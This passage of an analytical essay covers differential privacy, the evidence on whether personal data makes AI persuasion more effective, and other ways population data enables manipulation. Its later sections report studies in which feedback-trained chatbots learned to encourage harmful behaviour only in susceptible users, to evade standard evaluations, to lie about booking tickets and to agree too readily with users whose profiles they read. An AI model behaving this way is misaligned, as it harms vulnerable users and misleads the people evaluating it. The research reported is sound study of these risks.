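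The town can fix its problem by treating each household as a single unit, which for a house of ten means adding noise of scale 20 instead of 2. This would not work for the survey, because the correlation its organisers would have to hide holds across the whole population. They would have to treat everyone as one unit, and then they could publish nothing useful.

### Privately trained language models

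Developers can also train a language model with differential privacy. At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the model, limits the size of that change, and adds noise to the total. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch. It was the largest open model of its kind at the time, though far smaller than the leading chatbots.

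The guarantee in the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) has an ε of at most 2, so one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4, with a tiny allowance for exceptions. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person whose details appear in many sequences gets much weaker protection. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. The bound for all seven copies together, by the rule for groups, is e¹⁴, a factor of more than a million.

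*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that in practice the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

Tests of memorisation in VaultGemma have given the results one would expect from a guarantee that covers each sequence separately. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a harder test with 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a somewhat larger model that Google trained on the same mix of data without differential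 privacy. The researchers couldn't check which of these passages were in Google's training data.

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn patterns that appear in many sequences, and population-level inference depends on those patterns. In Staab and colleagues' example, a model connects the phrase "hook turn" with Melbourne. Many people have written about the city's unusual junctions, so limiting the effect of any one text doesn't hide that connection. Differential privacy in training also doesn't protect the comment that someone asks the model to analyse, because that comment is in the prompt, not the training data.

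Private training might still make a model worse at guessing traits by making it less knowledgeable. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the average share of claims that matched the real Wikipedia article.

| Topic of the article | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (no differential privacy) | GPT-2 XL (2019, no differential privacy) |
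|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43% | 52% | 28% |
| Science | 40% | 50% | 39% |
| Random topics | 22% | 27% | 18% |

VaultGemma was less accurate than Gemma 3 on all three kinds of topic, and on science it did no better than GPT-2 XL, a model released before any of those science articles existed. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. When trained without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or lower, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total.

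VaultGemma has a much lower ε, yet it clearly learned many facts. One likely reason is that Google trained it on about 500,000 sequences at a time, which makes the noise much smaller relative to what the examples have in common. The number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact therefore depends on the scale of training as well as on ε.

A model that misses rare facts may also miss rare cues, such as a phrase that only people in one small town use. None of these studies tested whether VaultGemma infers people's traits less accurately than ordinary models do. Even if it does, the protection comes from the model being less capable, which its developers are trying to fix. Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier, and they expect further research to narrow the gap.

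### The dispute over the 2020 census

In April 2021 the US Census Bureau published a demonstration of the differentially private system it planned to use for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues tested it by predicting the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The method combines the ethnic make-up of each census block with how common each surname is in different ethnic groups. The predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 census data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not provide "universal privacy protection".

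Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography, including Dwork and Naor, disagreed. Their paper, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), compares the prediction to a medical finding. Smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S, a 40-year-old, smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. Scientists discovered this link before he was born. The paper argues that if the discovery violated his privacy, science itself would be a privacy attack.

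They also argue that the prediction isn't really about the individual, because it can change if a voter moves to another neighbourhood or changes her name, even though her ethnicity stays the same. They see the result as a success for the new system because it protected each person's census response and kept the data useful for studying patterns.

Jayaraman and Evans write that someone harmed by an inference doesn't care whether it came from her own record or from a pattern in the data, and Cormode adds that the attacker doesn't care either. Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy covers such inferences. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists", because a promise of strong anonymity encourages people to share the data that companies then use to make predictions about others. He suspects that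 the industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, though he gives no evidence of that motive.

Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what should count as a violation of privacy. Cormode himself says that his attack doesn't break any guarantee of differential privacy. The ten researchers are right that Kenny and colleagues' result reveals no flaw in the census system. A system that stopped people from learning how surnames relate to ethnicity would also stop them from learning much else that a census is meant to show.

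Their claim that the prediction isn't about the individual is less convincing. It fits how someone builds the predictor, but not how a lender or campaign uses it on a named person. The comparison with smoking also works best when the knowledge is already public and helps the people it describes. A casino that privately discovers which browsing pattern goes with problem gambling has also learned a fact about the population, but few people would defend its use of that fact as science.

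Jayaraman and Evans offer a more practical test: what could an attacker infer without the release? If the pattern is already public, the release adds no risk. By this test, the census demonstration added little risk for North Carolina's voters, because statistics from the 2010 census were already available and gave equally good predictions. A model trained on a hospital's private records, however, could add risk. Even then, the release may be justified, since a medical study may be worth publishing even if insurers could misuse the results.

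### What the guarantee protects

Differential privacy does reduce some risks to contributors. Suppose an advertiser knows that a certain woman took part in the gambling survey and shows the browsing pattern, and also knows the answers of the other 9,999 people. If the organisers publish exact counts, he can subtract the other people's answers and find out for certain whether she has a gambling problem. If they add Laplace noise of scale 2 to the counts, he can't be certain. Changing her answer would lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, and each change can multiply his odds that she has a gambling problem by at most e^0.5, so the noisy table can multiply them by at most e, or about 2.7. If he started at 30%, he could end up no higher than about 54%.

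Attackers can expose contributors with much less information than that. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) attacked ordinary counts based on US census data, with fewer published counts than people. To rule out imputation, they first replaced everyone's value for one sensitive trait with a random one, so that the other traits couldn't help predict it. Their attack still identified 14% of the people with the target value, while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 of the others. The counts themselves must therefore have leaked information about individual records.

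The Census Bureau's older method of protecting data had a similar problem. Bun and colleagues say the system used in 2010 was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three-quarters of people's responses. For a language model, the equivalent risk is that it repeats a private email that appeared once in its training data. VaultGemma's guarantee limits this kind of memorisation.

Dwork and Naor give the example of an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. Under differential privacy, whether her record is in the database hardly affects her chance of getting insurance, so taking part and answering honestly adds very little to her risk.

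## Does knowing a person's traits make AI more persuasive?

Neither refusing consent nor differential privacy would stop a casino from estimating that the woman in the survey example has a 30% chance of having a gambling problem. That estimate might also help the casino persuade her to bet. Researchers test whether such knowledge makes AI more persuasive by giving an AI system information about some of the people it tries to persuade but not others, then comparing how much it influences each group.

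### When does tailoring pay?

Suppose the casino has a generic message and a tailored one written for people with a gambling problem. On a 100-point scale of willingness to bet, the tailored message moves those people 6 points more than the generic one does. It puts everyone else off slightly, so it moves them 1 point less. If p is the probability that a target has a gambling problem, the casino's expected gain from sending her the tailored message instead of the generic one is

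6p − 1 × (1 − p) = 7p − 1

| What the casino knows about her | Chance of a gambling problem | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 5% | −0.65 |
| She shows the browsing pattern (likelihood ratio 8) | 30% | +1.07 |
| She shows a much stronger cue (likelihood ratio 50) | 72% | +4.07 |
| She definitely has the problem | 100% | +6 |

(The gains use unrounded probabilities.) Tailoring breaks even at a probability of one in seven, so the casino would lose by tailoring on the base rate alone. This threshold depends on how much less the tailored message moves people it doesn't fit. If it moved them 6 points less instead of 1, the casino would need a probability above 50%, and the browsing pattern would no longer justify tailoring.

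Accurately guessing a person's trait helps persuade them only if people with and without the trait respond differently. If the tailored message worked 6 points better on everyone, the casino could send it to everyone without looking at their browsing.

Even when tailoring to a rare trait works, it raises the average effect only slightly. If the casino sends the tailored message to the 675 people who show the pattern, it gains 6 points from each of the 200 who have a gambling problem and loses 1 point from each of the other 475. The net gain is 725 points, an average of 0.07 across all 10,000 people. Even if the casino knew exactly who had a gambling problem, the average gain would be only 0.30 points.

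### The largest test

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest experimental study of how much people's responses differ. Across three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how much closer participants ended up to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

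The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave all of this information to a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

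Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found larger gains from most of the other things they varied:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the model | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
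| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply at each turn (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading its message | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size and differ in post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Picking the best reply is also a form of post-training, since it relies on a second model trained to predict which replies change people's minds. Picking replies this way helped the leading commercial models less, adding 0.63 points. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

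Based on the researchers' estimate of how computing power affects persuasiveness, a developer could match the gain from personalisation by slightly less than doubling the computing power used in pretraining. This comparison is less reliable for commercial models, because the estimated link between computing power and persuasiveness in those models was not clearly different from zero. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and more capable models might use personal information more effectively.

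Even the unpersonalised models could read participants' objections and respond to them, because each participant wrote at least two messages and usually several more. The 0.43 points therefore measure what background information adds to a conversation in which people are already explaining what they think.

A model that sends a single message gets no such replies, so background information might matter more there. The evidence doesn't clearly support this. Messages that AI wrote from people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones in the research cited by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*

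### What the positive results compared

Some well-known studies found that personalisation helps, but they didn't all compare a personalised message with an equally good generic one.

In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues tested advertisements matched to personalities they had inferred. This is one of the few tests of the whole process, from inferring people's traits to influencing them. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the matching increased clicks and purchases. But part of the comparison was with advertisements written for the opposite personality. An extravert may prefer an advertisement for extraverts to one for introverts, but like a good generic advertisement just as much as the matched one.

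Matz and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, in four studies with 1,788 participants. ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than its non-personalised ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). This is closer to the right comparison, and the studies used psychological traits, not only demographics. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcomes included how persuasive participants found the messages and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

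In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

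Gizmodo misreported this as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive". If GPT-4 and the human debaters had been equally persuasive, the figure would have been 50%. Salvi and colleagues also report an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate, which matches odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or about 1.81 to 1. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

That result compares people with GPT-4 that had personal information, so it doesn't show whether the information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The evidence on that is indirect. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 without the information also did better than people, but not significantly (p = 0.31). This suggests that the information helped, but two effects of similar size can produce one significant result and one non-significant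 result. Only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information could settle the question.

Political persuasion experiments by Lin and colleagues show why studies need a control group without personalisation. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), every chatbot in the first three experiments personalised its answers, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

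A 2024 study by Costello and colleagues has the same problem. Talking to a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, but every persuasive conversation was personalised, as Yazan and colleagues note, so the study can't show that personalisation caused the reduction. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper because its authors found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The authors say the findings still hold after a reanalysis.

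Direct tests were still rare at the end of 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. Several more have appeared in 2026, with mixed results.

### Appeals for donations

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured both the gain from tailoring a message to the right person and the loss from tailoring it to the wrong one. They divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short posts for cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's group, and some suited the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the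 posts and people wrote the rest.

In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, but posts written for the opposite group raised less than personalised ones. Without the generic posts as a comparison, personalisation would have looked effective.

The second study, with 642 participants, did find a gain. People gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to each charity with a personalised post, 11.1% with a generic one and 11.0% with one for the opposite group. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so better AI writing can't explain why the results differed. The difference may have come from the new human-written posts, the different participants or chance.

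An advertiser would draw very different conclusions from these figures. In the second study, wrong guesses barely reduced donations, so by that measure tailoring would be worthwhile if even 4% of the guesses were right. It would never be worthwhile judging by how persuasive participants found GPT-4.5's posts. On a seven-point scale, they rated its personalised posts 4.93, its generic posts 4.94 and its posts for the opposite group 4.55.

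A wrong guess probably matters less in real life than that last rating suggests, because Caffier and colleagues usually reversed all four traits at once, while a system that infers traits will more often get some right and others wrong.

### Tailored examples and relevant facts

Two 2026 experiments used the same model, GPT-5.4, to give people tailored advice and got opposite results.

Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. For some participants, it also explained them in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, opening with words like "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by a field such as nursing.

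The most persuasive assistant gave no personal explanations and kept a neutral tone. Adding personal explanations to this assistant reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Giving it a warm tone, with praise and emojis, reduced the effect by a similar amount. An assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the one that used neither. In every version, over half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

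The personal explanations may have distracted from the argument. They made the answers about 21 words longer, and an analogy from nursing gives readers no information about the cost of a flood barrier. When the researchers controlled for the answers' length and readability, the personal explanations alone no longer had a significant effect. Announcing the tailoring was also clumsy, and a subtler assistant might have been more persuasive.

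Rahman and colleagues had 240 people with some investing experience rank three anonymous drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI, and then rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tied each argument to their values or to facts about their lives, such as their income, household and occupation. In that group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the other participants. That group's rankings also moved closer to the AI's.

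The results may differ because personal information helps an AI persuade someone when it gives that person a reason to change their mind. A person's income and age affect how much risk they can afford to take with their savings, but have little to do with a city's flood budget. Matching the AI's style to a participant's personality gives the participant no reason to rank stocks differently, and it had no reliable effect on the rankings.

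Tailoring can persuade people even when it doesn't help them make better choices. Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to what would suit the participant, so the AI might tell two similar people that different companies suited someone of their age and income. The personal facts made an arbitrary recommendation sound suitable. Participants who got the tailored arguments didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct, so asking users how much they trust an AI system might not reveal this kind of influence.

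However, personal facts made almost no difference to participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company. The AI shifted those ratings toward its own ranking by 27.6 points with personal facts and 27.4 without them. No money was at stake, and with only three companies to rank, changing the order of two is easy. The AI without personal facts still knew each participant's initial ranking and their reasons for it, so it wasn't entirely generic.

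### Five days of advice

One conversation may be too short for personalisation to matter. To test longer use, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model started fresh each day. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for the third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and circumstances.

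After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the model's advice than people in the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that personalised advice may feel intrusive if it comes too early. That can't fully explain the result, because the model that personalised from earlier conversations had none to use yet. It differed from the control model only in being instructed to personalise. Willingness rose in all three groups over the week, and the questionnaire group largely caught up with the control group.

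On most other measures, personalisation made no clear difference. People didn't feel closer to the personalised models or find them more competent, and in a test of over-reliance they didn't accept more of the models' impossible suggestions. They did accept slightly more of the plausible suggestions from the model with a memory, but this result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the number of tests.

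In another exploratory result, people gradually revealed more personal information to the model with a memory than to the control model, although they didn't report doing so. If this holds up, remembering what users say could give an AI system more cues for inferring their traits, even if it doesn't make the system more persuasive.

The trial also wasn't a direct test of persuasion. The models gave advice on whatever the user brought up and, unlike a casino's chatbot, had no position to argue for.

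### Reading the body

A headset or watch can give an AI system cues that people may not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size, and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. In two of each person's four conversations, the model received the readings and instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

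While the sensing was secret, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. These differences are large, but the estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 24 participants. The extra shift in opinion with sensing was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 1.07.

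The bigger problem is that the researchers switched the readings and the instructions on and off together. With sensing on, the model asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which may have been more persuasive no matter who was listening. A better control would have given the model the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. If the model had been just as persuasive, the readings themselves would have added nothing. Wei and colleagues don't claim that the model recognised people's emotions correctly.

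After the researchers told participants about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. This might mean that warning people protects them. However, the warning always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could also have contributed to the drop. Participants' shifts in opinion also didn't clearly shrink.

### Reported traits and inferred traits

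Most of these experiments gave the model self-reported traits. Only Matz and colleagues' 2017 study and the headset study used inferred traits. Self-reports of ordinary traits, such as gender or politics, are usually right, so using them should make personalisation look more effective than it would be in practice. An advertiser relying on the model that Zaman and Garimella tested would have sent nearly half of the women messages written for men.

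Self-reports don't set an upper limit for every trait, though. People may hide a gambling problem from a questionnaire, or not recognise that they have one, even though their browsing reveals it. The experiments also relied heavily on demographics and existing opinions. The researchers Jacob Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to such traits shouldn't work on people who don't consider them important, and that personality and moral values are more promising, as Yazan and colleagues report. That fits earlier evidence that demographics explain very little of how people respond. The stock experiment did include people's values, but it mixed them with demographic facts, so nobody can tell which made the difference.

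None of the researchers in these experiments told a model about a person's serious weakness, such as an addiction or a debt, and instructed it to exploit that weakness. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve such an experiment. The existing experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary persuasion than about the kind of manipulation that worries people most.

A direct test of whether inferring traits makes a model more persuasive would use four versions of the same model. One would be given no information about the participant beforehand, one would be given the participant's reported traits, one would have to infer them, and one would be given another person's traits. Comparing the version given no information with the one that inferred traits would show how much inference adds to persuasiveness, and the other two would show how much mistaken inferences reduce it. None of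 the experiments above included all four versions.

### What an average can hide

Personalisation could have produced the average gain of 0.43 points by moving everyone by 0.43 points, or by moving one participant in 20 by 8.6 points and having no effect on the rest. The difference would matter a lot to a casino, which could make a lot of money from a few people who respond strongly.

No published study appears to have shown such a hidden effect. The closest evidence comes from the stock experiment, where an exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investing experience were more susceptible to the AI's advice. But that analysis looked at how much the AI influenced them overall, not how much the personal facts added to its influence.

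Large experiments could detect a hidden effect if it exists. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 points has a margin of error of about 0.2. For a group that makes up 5% of the participants, the margin would be about four and a half times as wide, or roughly 0.9 points, assuming opinions in the group vary as much as everyone else's. An effect of 8.6 points would be well outside that margin.

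But researchers can look for an effect only in groups they can identify. The background facts in that study were demographic and political, so its data can't show whether personalisation works unusually well on people who are lonely, in debt or addicted to gambling. If researchers recorded a hundred such traits and checked them all afterwards, about five would appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if none did. To guard against this, they would have to name the group before the experiment and then repeat the result with new participants.

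## How else can population data be used to manipulate people?

The average gain of 0.43 points from personalisation measures only the effect of an AI system adapting its words to each person. A manipulator can also use population data to choose whom to approach, decide what to offer them, or test messages on simulated people. And AI systems can learn to exploit some users, or to agree with them too readily, without anyone asking them to.

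### Choosing whom to approach

Suppose the casino sends the same message to everyone it contacts. The message persuades 10% of people with a gambling problem to sign up, but only 1% of everyone else. Each message costs $1, and each new customer is worth $50. The casino can send the message to 1,000 random people or to 1,000 people who show the browsing pattern.

| | Random people | People who show the pattern |
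|---|---|---|
| People with a gambling problem | 50 | 296 |
| Sign-ups from people with a problem | 5 | 29.6 |
| Sign-ups from everyone else | 9.5 | 7 |
| Casino's profit | −$275 | about $830 |

Selecting who receives the message raises problem gamblers' share of the people reached from 5% to 30%, and their share of the new customers from 34% to 81%, without making the message more persuasive. It also makes a campaign profitable that would otherwise have lost money, so some schemes may exist only because someone can find the people they work on.

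The clearest real case involved letters rather than chatbots. Between 2008 and 2017, employees of Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, knowingly sold fraudsters lists of people whom its models had picked as likely to respond to their letters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. The mass-produced letters falsely told people that they had won a large prize or a personal psychic service, which they could claim for a fee. Those who paid received nothing of value. The victims were disproportionately elderly or otherwise vulnerable.

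Epsilon admitted selling these schemes data on more than 30 million people. Some of it came from charities and other legitimate clients, so donating to charity could help put someone on a fraudster's list. Epsilon's algorithms drew on a database of 100 million American households, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which also reported prison sentences of ten and four years for two of the employees. The case shows that fraudsters buy this kind of selection, but not how many more victims they found than they would have by writing to people at random.

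An advertising system can select vulnerable people without anyone intending it to. Meta's system is designed to show people ads that match their interests, so users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to internal company documents. Reuters reported on the documents in November 2025, in an article republished on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a "selective view" and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

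The British gambler RTM argued that Sky Betting and Gaming's targeted marketing made him gamble and lose more. Nobody has yet established this. According to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the trial judge found that the firm had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, but the appeal judges held that the trial judge wasn't entitled to make that finding.

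A manipulator could also choose when to approach someone. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warn of an "intention economy" in which AI assistants forecast what people are about to want and sell that forecast to companies. In their example, an assistant reminds a user that she felt overworked and offers to book her a cinema ticket. They see early signs of this market in technology companies' statements and research, but describe it as an aspiration for now.

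### Choosing what to offer

A platform can learn from other users' data which products will tempt someone, even if those products are bad for her. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes when this knowledge harms users and when it helps them.

In the model, every product is either good or worthless. A buyer learns that a product is worthless only when she gets bad news about it, such as an unexpected fee. Some worthless products are "glossy", meaning that a feature such as an attractive design or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while. The buyer knows that glossy products exist but can't tell which ones they are. The platform can tell because it has seen how similar people reacted to them. The platform charges her what she believes the product is worth on average.

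Suppose a good product is worth $100 to her and a worthless one $0. Half of all products are good, and 40% of the worthless ones are glossy. The platform has two products that look equally promising to her, but it knows that one is glossy and the other isn't.

If the gloss never wears off, the platform will offer her the glossy product. She pays $50 at first. As time passes without bad news, she becomes more confident and the price rises towards $71, even though the product is worth nothing. The other product would be riskier for the platform, because there is a 37.5% chance that it is worthless and she would eventually find out if it were.

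If the gloss wears off almost immediately, the platform will offer the other product first, because she would soon discover that the glossy one is worthless. Her first purchase then costs $50 and is worth $62.50 on average. The platform has the same information in both cases, but how long the gloss lasts determines whether the platform uses that information for or against her.

When gloss lasts, a wider choice of products makes buyers worse off. In this example, each product has a 20% chance of being glossy, so a platform with two products has at least one glossy product to offer 36% of the time, and a platform with ten does 89% of the time.

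The harm depends on the buyer not realising that the platform knows more than she does. If she did, she could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and the platform might be unable to profit from its knowledge. The assumption that she doesn't realise seems plausible, given how poorly Wang and Feamster's participants judged what a model could infer. But Acemoglu and colleagues' account is theoretical, and they don't measure how often platforms behave this way. They suggest credit cards and subscriptions with delayed costs as possible examples.

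### Testing messages on simulated people

An advertiser can use a language model to simulate how a thousand different people would react to several messages, then send real people only the messages that did best. The model has learned from text by huge numbers of people, and the advertiser can add survey answers to make each simulated person more specific.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments first published in 2022. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated participants reproduced the human pattern in all three experiments when they decided alone. When they decided in groups, the change in wording or circumstances moved them in the same direction as real people in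 five of six comparisons.

Coin tosses would get at least five of the six directions right about 11% of the time, so the group result is encouraging but not conclusive. The simulated size of an effect could also be wrong even when its direction was right. And the original results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they would be for a new message.

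Other researchers have tested "digital twins", simulations of specific people based on what those people said about themselves. In one of its tests, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the twins' judgments of fairness were close to those of real consumers on average, but varied less. The twins were also far more accurate than real consumers about what various fees meant, and their politics predicted their views on regulation more closely than real consumers' politics did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins captured people's broad profiles but gave more rational answers than people do on classic tests of biased judgment.

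These errors would be a particular problem for a manipulator, because manipulation often relies on people making mistakes. A simulated buyer who understands every fee won't fall for a confusing one. Simulations may therefore predict reactions to honest arguments better than reactions to tricks, although they can still show some biases, as GPT-4o did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Simulations may also be poor at identifying unusually susceptible people, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that simulated people tend to be too alike.

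Even weak predictions can help someone who has many messages to choose from. Suppose an advertiser has 100 messages whose actual effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a simulation's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those effects. The highest of 100 scores is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the message with that score will on average be about 0.75 points (0.3 × 2.5) more persuasive than a typical one. The advertiser could then send that message to everyone.

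That calculation shows only what could happen. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations in a similar way, to choose which experiments are worth running on real people, but they didn't test persuasive messages.

### Learning from users' approval

A developer can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. If some users reward harmful answers, the chatbot may learn to give harmful answers to people like them, without the developer naming a trait or asking for manipulation.

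Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, to act as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Another AI model rated the responses as the users would. Only 2% of the users approved when the therapist encouraged the harmful behavior. After several rounds of training, the model encouraged those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

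Targeting only 2% of users requires a strong cue. Suppose encouragement gains one unit of approval from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging a user then increases expected approval only if she is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the cue needs a likelihood ratio above 49, about six times that of the browsing pattern.

The simulated users' background descriptions contained such a cue, suggesting that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the others were independent. Williams and colleagues report that the model still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't reveal that they were gullible. But the users must have differed in some way that the model could learn from, and real users may be harder to tell apart.

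The selective behaviour was also hard to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. In another experiment, a model learned to lie to users about having booked their tickets. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training data, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

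Larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour. Nobody appears to have replicated the targeting result with real users. Such a test would raise serious ethical problems, since the chatbot might learn to encourage people to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues cite as the closest evidence a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers.

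Whether real users would push a chatbot in this direction depends on which answers they reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, people chose the more agreeable answer 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference was similar in one of the other datasets and almost absent in the third.

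Much of this preference was reasonable, because people often chose agreement when the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer grew to 23 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. A chatbot could learn to exploit this kind of difference between users, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices to test whether it would.

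### Agreeing too readily with a familiar user

A chatbot can also adapt to a user without further training. Many assistants now keep a profile of each user and read it before they answer. To test the effect of these profiles, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people. Each message contained a claim that a good answer should question or qualify. They measured how often 14 models wrongly agreed with these claims, with and without information about the user.

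| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.4 points |
| Long personal conversations, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
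| A long conversation about maths and science only | −1.5 points |

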